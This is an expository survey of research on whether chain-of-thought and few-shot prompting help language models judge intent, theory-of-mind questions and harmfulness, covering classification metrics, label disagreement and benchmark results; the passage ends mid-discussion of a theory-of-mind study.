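# Chain-of-thought and few-shot prompting for judging intent and harm: when written reasoning helps and when it hurts

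## The tasks, the prompts and the measures

Chain-of-thought prompting and few-shot prompting are two ways of putting a question to a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text, or prompt, it receives. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out reasoning before it answers. This written reasoning is called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples before the real question. Both methods became known through their use on problems with checkable answers, especially school arithmetic. People now also use them to judge what somebody believes or intends, and whether a message is harmful.

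### Two families of task

Social reasoning is working out what a person believes, wants, means or intends. The underlying ability is called theory of mind, which Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) define in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* as the capacity to infer mental states that nobody can observe directly. The standard test is a short story, such as one in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves them to a coat pocket while she is away. The question is where Anna will look first. The answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know the keys were moved, and a model that tracks only where the keys are will get it wrong.

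Each layer of belief makes the question harder. "Where are the keys?" is a zeroth-order question, "Where does Anna think they are?" is first-order, and "Where does Ben think Anna thinks they are?" is second-order. Gong and colleagues use three benchmarks (standard test sets). HiToM has questions up to the fourth order and includes characters who deceive each other, ToMATO draws its questions from conversations between role-playing agents, and ToMBench covers a wide range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The same family of tasks includes understanding implied meaning, such as recognising that someone who answers "Are you coming tonight?" with "I have an exam at eight" has declined.

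Safety classification means labelling a request, a reply or a post as harmful or harmless, or naming the rule it breaks. For example, a moderator might label the post "Nobody from that country should be allowed in our schools" as harmful under a rule against calls to exclude people because of their nationality. Chatbot companies often use a guard model for this, which is a separate model that checks users' requests and the chatbot's replies. The guard model has to catch harmful requests, including jailbreaks (requests worded to get past the safeguards), while letting ordinary ones through.

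Both families depend on intent, because the same words can serve different purposes. "I'm going to kill you" can be a threat from a stranger, a joke between friends, or a quotation in a police report. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) point out that people hide malicious requests inside fiction, role-play or lessons, while innocent requests can contain alarming words. They therefore have the classifier state the user's goal before it gives a label.

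Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, as in quotation. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied this distinction to posts that rebut hate or misinformation. For example, one person writes that the mRNA vaccine is an experimental gene therapy, and another repeats the phrase to say that it is false. GPT-4, now an old model, flagged 15.78% of such rebuttals as hateful or misinforming when it had also mistaken the mention for a use, compared with 4.54% when it had recognised the mention.

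Platform rules also depend on intent. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy lets users quote slurs to condemn or report them, or use slurs self-referentially, if the intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. Sometimes the text alone is not enough to judge intent. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which listeners hear as neutral or abusive depending on the tone of voice, and a model cannot recover that tone from a transcript by reasoning at greater length.

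### One message under four prompts

Suppose a member of a group chat about television writes, "If Dan spoils one more finale I'm going to end him." The model has to decide whether this message threatens violence, yes or no. The right answer is no. The table shows four ways to ask the question, with invented examples of good outputs.

| Prompt | What accompanies the message and the question | What the model writes |
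|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Answer with one word." | No. |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | "Let's think step by step." | "End him" can mean kill. The complaint is about a spoiled finale, though, and the phrase is a common exaggeration. No. |
| Few-shot | Two solved examples. "I know your street and I'm coming tonight": yes. "My boss will kill me if I'm late": no. | No. |
| Few-shot with written reasoning | The same two examples, each with a reason before its label. "The writer claims to know where the reader lives and announces a visit: yes." "The writer expects a telling-off and uses an idiom: no." | The writer is annoyed about a finale and uses an idiom. No. |

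"Zero-shot" means that the prompt has no solved examples, so the direct prompt in the first row is zero-shot as well.

The trace comes before the answer. A model generates each piece of its output from everything before it, so reasoning can change a verdict that follows it but not one already given. The change may be for the worse. Under the second prompt, the model might also write that the message names a target, sets a condition and announces a killing, and therefore meets the definition of a threat. Each step is defensible if the message is taken literally, but the verdict is a false alarm.

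Scores also depend on how the label is extracted from the output. A direct answer contains only the label, but a program has to find the label within a chain of thought. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) compared the two styles on 20 datasets and tailored their extraction program to each model and dataset. They also checked that the "direct" prompts produced the answer early in the output. Without such checks, a comparison can measure differences in formatting, or compare two prompts that both elicit reasoning, one slightly less than the other.

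### From asking for steps to setting an amount

Few-shot prompting of large models dates from May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Until then, researchers usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples and so changing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, as many as would fit. They used "one-shot" for a single example and "zero-shot" for an instruction alone. They took no position on whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. That question remains open for judgements of harm, since the examples might convey the moderator's rule or only the format of the answer.

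Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written reasoning between the question and answer in each example of a few-shot prompt. Eight handwritten examples more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. On problems that needed only one step, accuracy improved very little or fell.

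In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues prompted models to write out their reasoning without giving them examples. Their method calls the model twice. The first prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" and yields the trace. The second contains the question, the trace and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", and yields the label. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, but commonsense questions showed no gain. Sprague and colleagues later found a similar pattern across more than 100 papers, with the benefits concentrated in mathematics and logic.

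Developers then moved the reasoning into training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The company used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model's accuracy rose with the time it spent thinking. Such models are called reasoning models, and telling them to reason adds little. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave three of them 198 doctoral-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, 25 times each, with and without "Think step by step". The instruction changed average scores by +2.9%, +3.1% and −3.3%, and answers took 20 to 80% longer. The result may not hold for threats and jokes, which are a different kind of question. Meincke and colleagues also noticed that many ordinary models reason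 briefly without being asked, so removing the instruction from a prompt does not reliably remove the reasoning.

Developers therefore now have to consider how much thinking to allow. OpenAI's current developer guide lists effort settings from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts all of them. The guide gives classification as a common use for "none" and recommends "medium" for tasks that involve judgement. Deciding whether a post is a threat fits both descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude models determine whether to think and for how long on each request, with an effort setting as soft guidance.

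The best design is a same-base comparison, which holds the model and the data fixed and changes only whether the model writes a trace. Gong and colleagues could do this with Qwen3-8B, an open model that runs with thinking on or off using the same weights. Their comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is looser, because those two models also differ in training. Some recent models always think, so an experimenter can compare low effort with high effort but not thinking with no thinking. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting "none", and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* lists Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 as models on which a developer cannot disable thinking.

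### Counting the errors

Gong and colleagues score their multiple-choice questions by accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Safety classification needs other measures, because harmful messages are usually rare and missing one has different consequences from flagging a harmless message. If 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest is 90% accurate, but only 90 of the 1,080 messages it flags are harmful.

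| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful messages | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 harmless messages | 990 | 8,910 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier catches, here 90/100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 990/9,900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90/1,080, or about 8%. A human reviewer would dismiss eleven flagged messages for every one that was harmful. Accuracy does not reflect this problem, since it is 90% here and would be 99% for a classifier that flagged nothing.

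F1 combines precision and recall into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The classifier above has an F1 of about 0.15. On a test set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless messages, its recall and false positive rate would be the same, but its precision would rise to 90% and its F1 to 0.90. F1 therefore depends on the mix of messages as well as the classifier, and a high score on a balanced benchmark is little evidence of how well the classifier will do on a platform where one message in a hundred is harmful. When there are several rules to enforce, researchers often report macro F1, which averages the F1 of each category so that a rare offence counts as much as a common one.

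Many classifiers give each message a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score is above a chosen decision threshold. Suppose that raising the threshold cuts recall in the example to 70% and the false positive rate to 1%. The classifier then flags 70 harmful and 99 harmless messages, and precision rises to about 41%. Its recall at 1% false positives is 70%, a useful figure for any service that must keep false alarms rare. This measure depends on how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones, so a prompt that improves F1 at the ordinary threshold may do worse at a strict one.

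Different measures apply when a chatbot judges a request and then acts on that judgement. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it helps with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it turns down. A model that refuses every request has a harmful compliance rate of 0% but an over-refusal rate of 100%.

### Disputed labels

All these measures compare the model's label with a human one. The plot determines the right answer in the story of Anna's keys, but nothing comparable settles whether something is harmful, and competent people disagree about it.

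Ferrao and colleagues had annotators label 1,275 prompts, chosen because an automatic classifier had been unsure about them. On the prompts that more than one person labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.55. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. If two annotators each call half the prompts harmful, a kappa of 0.55 means that they agree on about 78 in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The new labels matched those of the original dataset on only 72% of prompts, so a classifier that reproduced the new labels perfectly would score 72% accuracy against the old ones. Both figures would presumably be higher for easier prompts, but people would hope for written reasoning to help with the hard ones.

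Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate each of 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed most about prompts in the middle-to-high range of harm. One prompt that divided the raters asked which objects the academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents, a question that could come from a nurse or from someone in danger. Some of the disagreement was systematic. For example, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. However, the content of the prompt explained far more of the variation than the raters' traits did. Li and colleagues conclude that a yes-or-no label loses information about which people find which prompts harmful.

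Annotators still disagree when they are models rather than people. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI annotators gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20% of samples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and argues from earlier work that human annotators would probably disagree more often.

The effect of label errors on a comparison between two prompts depends on the kind of error. If 15% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the accuracy gap between the prompts is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.7, so a true advantage of ten points shows up as seven, and the better prompt still tends to score higher. Systematic error is worse because it can favour the wrong prompt. For example, if the annotators habitually marked role-play requests as harmful, a prompt that merely made the model more likely to flag role-play would gain points,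 and a prompt that helped it recognise harmless fiction would lose them.

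## Why written reasoning helps some tasks and not others

A model that writes a reasoning trace works from the same message as a model that answers at once. It has no extra evidence about who sent the message or what happened next, so any improvement in its verdict must come from better use of the same words.

### No new information about the case

Call the input X, the correct label Y and the trace R. X contains everything in the prompt, such as the post, the rule and any solved examples. The model generates R from X and some random draws, which vary its choice of words and have no connection with whether the post is harmful. So for an ideal reader who already knows X, reading R leaves the probability of each label where it was:

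$$P(Y \mid X, R) = P(Y \mid X), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad I(Y; R \mid X) = 0$$

The second expression is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much R reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who knows X.

*Probe Before You Preach* (Xu and Yu, 2026) derives this result for mathematics tutoring, where the hidden Y is a pupil's misconception. A pupil who answers that (−2)² is −4 may have squared the 2 and then put the minus sign back, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes give −4, so writing more about the answer does not reveal which one the pupil made. Asking the pupil for (−3)² would help, because the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6. The result assumes a fixed model that sees only the question and the answer. The pupil's working would be new information, as would a search result or user reply that arrived in the middle of a trace.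 Facts learned in training would not be, because they are already in the model's weights.

The same limit applies to judgements of harm. If a certain wording is a joke in 60% of cases and a threat in 40%, and nothing else in the prompt separates the two, the best policy is to always answer "joke". This is right 60% of the time, and reasoning about the wording cannot improve on that.

### More computation on the same message

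That limit applies to a reader who extracts everything X contains, and real models do not reach it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, calls the argument almost true by definition and points out that it "concerns information, not computation".

The difference is easiest to see with an encrypted message. The ciphertext contains everything that the plain text does, but hardly anyone can use it until somebody decrypts it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Let V be the set of prediction methods that an observer can actually carry out. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average error that any method in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, with error measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, and let H_V(Y | ∅) be the same quantity without X. The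 usable information is the difference:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information, which processing cannot increase. If V is limited, processing can increase usable information, as when decrypting a message raises it from about zero to whatever a reader of plain text can get from the message.

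A trace can do something similar for a language model. Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the results of the layer below. Each pass produces one token (a word or part of a word). A longer prompt gives each layer more to compute in parallel but adds no layers, so it doesn't increase the number of steps that can build on one another within a pass. Once the model has written a token, though, the next pass can build on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that writing T intermediate steps raises the number of possible serial steps from roughly the model's depth to T. The trace has to be long enough for this to matter. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a trace growing only with the logarithm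 of the input's length adds little power, while one growing in proportion to the input's length adds much more on sequential problems.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a problem designed to require sequential steps. The model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to work out the result of applying them in order. For long enough lists, a model limited to a fixed number of passes can't do better than guessing. When small transformers learned to write down the running result after each rearrangement, they solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 items. Deleting this written trace just before the model answered reduced accuracy to chance. Models without a trace could solve only short lists, though adding layers let them solve somewhat longer ones.

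They also deleted traces from open reasoning models working on competition mathematics, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the trace did no harm, but shuffling its tokens was as bad as deleting it. Once the trace is complete, the model can use the intermediate results in it whatever order the sentences are in.

### An insult and a rule with two exceptions

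Written reasoning should help when a verdict requires more interdependent steps than the model can complete in one pass. When one pass is enough, writing out the reasoning should add little and give the model more chances to make mistakes.

Suppose a model gets each written step right 97% of the time and one wrong step makes the verdict wrong. A five-step chain is then right 0.97⁵ ≈ 86% of the time, so writing out the steps helps only if the model would otherwise be right less often than that. A thirty-step chain is right about 40% of the time. This rough estimate is pessimistic because models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

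The first example is the comment "You're a worthless idiot and everyone here hates you", judged under a rule against personal abuse. Both the insult and its target are explicit. A model can write that the comment insults the reader and therefore breaks the rule, but this only restates the verdict at greater length. It can also start speculating about whether the two people are friends, which the message gives no way to determine.

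Suppose a rule says to remove any post that gives a person's home address, unless the address is the poster's own or is also a place of business. Someone writes, "Don't book the dog groomer at 14 Mill Lane. She works from her front room, and my terrier came home with a cut ear."

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the post give a home address? | Yes. She works from her front room, so she lives there. |
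| Is it the poster's own address? | No. The poster is a customer. |
| Is it also a place of business? | Yes. She grooms dogs there. |
| Verdict, from the three findings | The second exception applies, so the post stays up. |

An angry complaint that contains somebody's home address looks like a violation, so a model that answers quickly may well get it wrong. Written reasoning lets the model write down the three findings and combine them.

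Even so, this problem is much shallower than a list of 128 rearrangements. The three checks don't depend on one another, so a model could in principle do them in parallel in one pass and combine the results a few layers later. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, and they don't imply that any current model needs a trace for a two-sentence post. A trace would likely help here because a model that writes out each check is less likely to skip an exception. The case for a trace would be stronger if the exceptions were nested, for example if the business exception stopped applying once the owner had asked for the address to be taken down, unless the address still appeared on her own website.

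Each check also requires a judgement about language, such as whether "works from her front room" means that she lives there. Writing the question down does not by itself make the model better at answering it, so experiments are needed to show whether traces help in practice. In Na's experiment on guard models, traces did not improve accuracy.

### Where the measured gains are

The broadest evidence comes from Sprague and colleagues, whose literature survey and experiments fit the prediction well. They searched all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic tasks such as tracking objects or sorting words, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Across all other categories, average performance was 56.8 with chain-of-thought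 prompting and 56.1 without it. Those categories included text classification, where they placed hate speech and misinformation detection.

Their own tests used 14 models. These are the average accuracies, without solved examples in the prompt:

| Type of task | Direct answer | With a trace | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
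| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

"Soft reasoning" here means questions in ordinary language that take more than a simple inference. Judging intent is most like the tasks in the bottom two rows. SiQA, one of the commonsense datasets, asks about everyday social situations, such as why somebody did something or how they will feel afterwards. Nine of the 14 models did worse on it with a trace, four did better and one scored the same. The largest gain was 2.4 points, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the largest loss, at 4.6 points.

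The gain from written reasoning on knowledge questions came mostly from questions involving mathematics. Much of the gain was on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. Sprague and colleagues sorted these questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Questions with an equals sign accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. For the questions without mathematics, they found no feature that predicted when written reasoning would help.

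They then looked at which part of the work benefits from written reasoning. For mathematics and logic problems, they had models write a formal plan, such as a short Python program, and compared different ways of carrying it out. Answering right after writing the plan gave only a small part of the benefit. Most of it came from carrying out the plan step by step in writing, and having a program execute the plan usually did better still. This supports the account of traces as storage for intermediate results. It also suggests that written reasoning may help less with judgements of harm, where there is usually little to carry out once the model has worked out what the message means.

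The murder mysteries in MuSR may be the dataset closest to a moderation rule, because the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity. The model has to infer each of these from a story and then combine them, as in the case of the dog groomer. Traces gave moderate gains on the mysteries. The effect can also depend on the model. On another MuSR task, about assigning people to jobs, ten of the 14 models did worse with a trace, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 63.2% to 80.4%.

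All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length as later models were. However, more recent work on classification has produced similar results. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared seven prompting strategies across ten models and five text-classification datasets, and found that explicit reasoning cannot be assumed to help with such tasks.

### Tasks where thinking makes people worse

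Small average gains could hide large losses on particular tasks. To look for such losses, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, drew on psychology to choose six tasks on which people do worse when they deliberate or explain themselves. They expected reasoning to hurt models too, but only where the cause of people's difficulty also applies to models. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

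| Task | Direct answer | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters follows a hidden grammar | 94.0% | 62.5% |
| Recognising the same face in another photograph | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction between two statements | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging the water level in tilted cups | 38% | 40% |
| Choosing the best of four flats, with a clear winner | 80% | 87% |

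In the first three tasks, written reasoning hurt models as well as people. The pattern in the grammar task is statistical and hard to put into words, and people who try to state it settle on a rule that is too simple. On this task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 points below GPT-4o. A method that explores several lines of reasoning raised GPT-4o's score with a trace only to 64.6%. When people describe faces, they tend to name single features, but recognition depends more on how the features fit together. All six models that Liu and colleagues tested on faces lost accuracy with a trace, though one model's drop could have been chance.

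The vehicle task is the most relevant to moderation. The model sees ten vehicles, guesses a yes-or-no label for each, gets feedback, and repeats the list until every label is right. One feature predicts the label 80% of the time. Each vehicle also has a different colour, so a model can get all ten right by remembering the label for each colour. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got every label right by the second or third round. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it stayed at about eight out of ten, the score it would get from the 80% feature alone, even though the correct answers were in its prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 2.3 rounds when answering directly and 6.4 with written reasoning, and Claude 3 Opus needed 2.4 and 5.5.

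The dog groomer's post and the vehicles both involve exceptions, but written reasoning helps with the first and hurts with the second. The address rule states its exceptions, so a model can check them one by one in its trace. The exceptions among the vehicles exist only as past cases, and reasoning led the models towards a tidy rule that ignored them. Moderation on a platform with many unexplained past exceptions might be more like the vehicle task. The comparison is loose, though, since the exceptions in the experiment were arbitrary and real moderators usually have reasons.

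The drop in performance seen in people did not carry over to models in the other three tasks, and Liu and colleagues suggest a reason for each. People asked to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true get worse at noticing the contradiction. GPT-4o was close to chance on this task when it answered directly, so its score could not fall much, and the task is one of logic, where traces usually help. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best direct score, 73.2%, and fell to 68.2% with a trace. In the cup task, people do well when they imagine tilting the cups, which models probably cannot do with or without a trace, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In the flat-hunting task, people forget most of the details, whereas a model can reread them. However, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the closest choices, largely because it often gave no answer after reasoning.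 Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that, in adapting these three tasks for models, they may have removed whatever makes people do worse.

Liu and colleagues picked the six tasks because they expected reasoning to hurt performance on them, so the results cannot show how often reasoning does harm in everyday use. Their way of choosing tasks does find failures, since their 50 results contained significantly more losses, and larger ones, than 378 results from Sprague and colleagues. None of the tasks involved hate speech or threats. Recognising sarcasm or menace may resemble recognising a face, in that people often notice it before they can explain it, but this is an untested guess.

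### Higher averages, less consistent answers

An average can also hide changes in how reliably a model answers the same question. Meincke and colleagues asked each science question 25 times for their June 2025 Wharton School report, which let them measure this. They tested three reasoning models, whose average scores barely changed, and five models without built-in reasoning. "Think step by step" raised the average scores of these five by between 4.4% (GPT-4o-mini, not statistically significant) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash), compared with an instruction to answer without any explanation.

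If a question counts only when the model gets it right all 25 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gained 10.1% and GPT-4o showed no significant change, but the other three models got significantly worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2%. Reasoning helped with hard questions but introduced occasional errors on questions the models had answered correctly every time without it. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 13.1% on the same measure. The measure is strict, because a model that is right 97% of the time on a question has only a 47% chance of being right 25 times in a row.

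Occasional errors matter in moderation because two people who post the same sentence should get the same verdict. Delay also matters if a check has to finish before a message appears. For models without built-in reasoning, the chain-of-thought instruction added 5 to 15 seconds to a response, an increase of 35 to 600%. It added 10 to 20 seconds for reasoning models, which was a smaller percentage increase because they were slower to begin with. The tests used models available by June 2025 and doctoral-level science questions, which should favour reasoning more than most moderation decisions do.

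### When the trace gets too long

Reasoning models can produce traces thousands of tokens long, and their accuracy often rises at first with the length of the trace and then falls. In one experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then dropped to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes this rise and fall as common and reports that models sometimes write tens or hundreds of times more than necessary on trivial problems.

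Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that errors build up, as in the calculation above, because each extra step is another chance to go wrong. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) credits this explanation to Wu and colleagues, who also found that the best reasoning length gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper itself attributes the errors to limits on a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked models' answers as their reasoning grew and found that longer reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers.

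*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks built to bring out such failures. In the simplest, the model has to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with some irrelevant probabilities or computer code. With mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right after little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% with long traces. DeepSeek-R1 answered each question five times, and with five distractions its accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest traces to 30% for the longest. Comparing answers to the same questions keeps difficulty equal, but it doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more once it has gone wrong. The drop for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence, since it also appeared when Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget.

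Some models also made mistakes because a question looked familiar. Gema and colleagues wrote easy questions in the style of famous puzzles. In one, they described the chance that people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 tried to solve the famous puzzle instead, and did worse the longer they reasoned. A safety classifier could similarly misjudge a harmless request worded like a well-known jailbreak.

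The task in Gema and colleagues' study that most resembles judging intent is predicting a student's grade from facts about the student's life. Study hours are by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the grade. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours. As its reasoning traces grew longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predict much less, and its errors increased. When the prompt included 16 students with known grades, it continued to rely mainly on study hours at every reasoning length. Judging a possible threat also requires weighing cues, and some, such as swearing or capital letters, may be easy to write about but less informative.

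These results are a reason for caution about judgement tasks, but they don't measure performance on them, because none of the tasks tested has labels for harm. The effects also varied between models. On the grades task without examples, Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning, while several other models showed no clear trend. Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic tests.

The evidence from social questions is mixed as well. Gong and colleagues found that longer deliberation was associated with wrong answers about people's beliefs. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions, extended thinking helped with social intent but hurt in some other categories, such as trick questions about the scope of a word. The suggested explanation is that a model's first reading of a social remark is often too literal, and more thinking lets it correct that reading. On the trick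 questions, the first reading was sometimes right, and more thinking led the model to abandon it.

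## Inferring beliefs, intentions and implied meaning

Stories about mistaken beliefs look well suited to written reasoning because the answers follow from a sequence of events that a model can write down. Wu, He and colleagues introduced HiToM, a benchmark of such stories, in *HI-TOM* (2023). In one story, five people start in a room with a green pepper. They leave one at a time, and some move the pepper before they go.

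| Event | Where the pepper is afterwards |
|---|---|
| Everyone enters the room | Blue suitcase |
| Sophia moves the pepper and leaves | Blue bottle |
| Jacob does nothing and leaves | Blue bottle |
| Lily moves the pepper and leaves | Green pantry |
| Lucas does nothing and leaves | Green pantry |
| Alexander moves the pepper and leaves | Blue suitcase |

The pepper ends up in the blue suitcase. Lucas thinks it is in the green pantry, because he saw Lily put it there and left before Alexander moved it. A second-order question would be where Lucas thinks Sophia thinks the pepper is. Lucas saw Sophia leave while it was in the blue bottle, before Lily moved it, so the answer is the blue bottle.

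Every question of this kind about this story can be answered by finding which of the people it names left first. If the characters assume that the pepper stays where they last saw it, the answer is where it was when that person left. For example, the answer to "Where does Alexander think Lucas thinks Lily thinks Jacob thinks the pepper is?" is the blue bottle, because Jacob left first and the pepper was there when he did. Some HiToM stories are harder because the characters also lie about where the object is. According to *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), each question has 15 possible answers, so guessing scores about 6.7%.

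### Nine models on three benchmarks

Gong and colleagues tested five reasoning models and four models without built-in reasoning on HiToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. Each row of the table pairs a model that does not reason, listed first, with one that does. Both scores come from the same weights only in the two Qwen3 rows.

| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
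| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7% → 54.7% | 82.2% → 79.2% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |

The reasoning model scored higher than the non-reasoning model in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO, though some of the gaps are tiny. On HiToM, the reasoning model scored higher in all five pairs on first-order questions and on questions about where the object really is, but lower in three of the five pairs from the second order upwards. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 76.2% to 65.0% on first-order questions, but lost by 19.6% to 60.8% on fourth-order questions.

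The other two benchmarks are less like puzzles. For *ToMATO* (2025), Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues had a language model play both characters in a conversation and generate their thoughts as well as their words. In one conversation, Liam tells Ethan that they have been friends for years and that he can tell something is wrong. The question is how Liam feels, and the options include that he is frustrated and worried that Ethan is hiding something, or that he is anxious about raising a sensitive subject. Many readers would accept either, so a low score may partly reflect disagreement with the generated thoughts.

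*ToMBench* (2024) covers 31 abilities in eight tasks. In one story, a manager has just looked through an employee's review form and nods to him as he walks past. The expected answer is that the manager wants to tell him he is getting a high evaluation.

Gong and colleagues write that reasoning models consistently do better on beliefs and intentions, but their figures support this only for beliefs. On ToMBench, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score on beliefs from 65.6% to 83.3%. On ToMBench's questions about intentions, reasoning models scored between 2.3 points lower and 1.5 points higher than the models they were paired with. On ToMATO's questions about intentions, the reasoning model scored lower in all five pairs, by as much as 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

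Reasoning hardly changes the accuracy of some other models. *OmniToM* (2026) compared reasoning settings on a task where models label characters' beliefs in 21 stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 92.97% of the time with thinking off and 92.92% with it on, and GPT-5 scored 92.0% at low effort and 92.5% at medium.

### Whether long thinking causes the errors

Gong and colleagues attribute the losses to thinking for too long. Most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM came in responses of around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, while its correct responses were much shorter. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because fourth-order questions are harder and take more words to work through, so longer responses would be wrong more often even if length did no harm.

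They therefore also varied the amount of thinking on the same questions, which removes the effect of difficulty. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference. They also capped the thinking of open models. Limiting Qwen3-8B to 1,500 thinking tokens raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%.

However, cut-off responses could also explain much of this. Gong and colleagues limited the output to 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text has roughly four or five characters per token, so a response that reached the limit would be about 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, which is where DeepSeek-R1's errors are concentrated. A model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning never gives an answer, and presumably scores zero on that question. Gong and colleagues do not report how often this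 happened, either in the paper or in its appendices.

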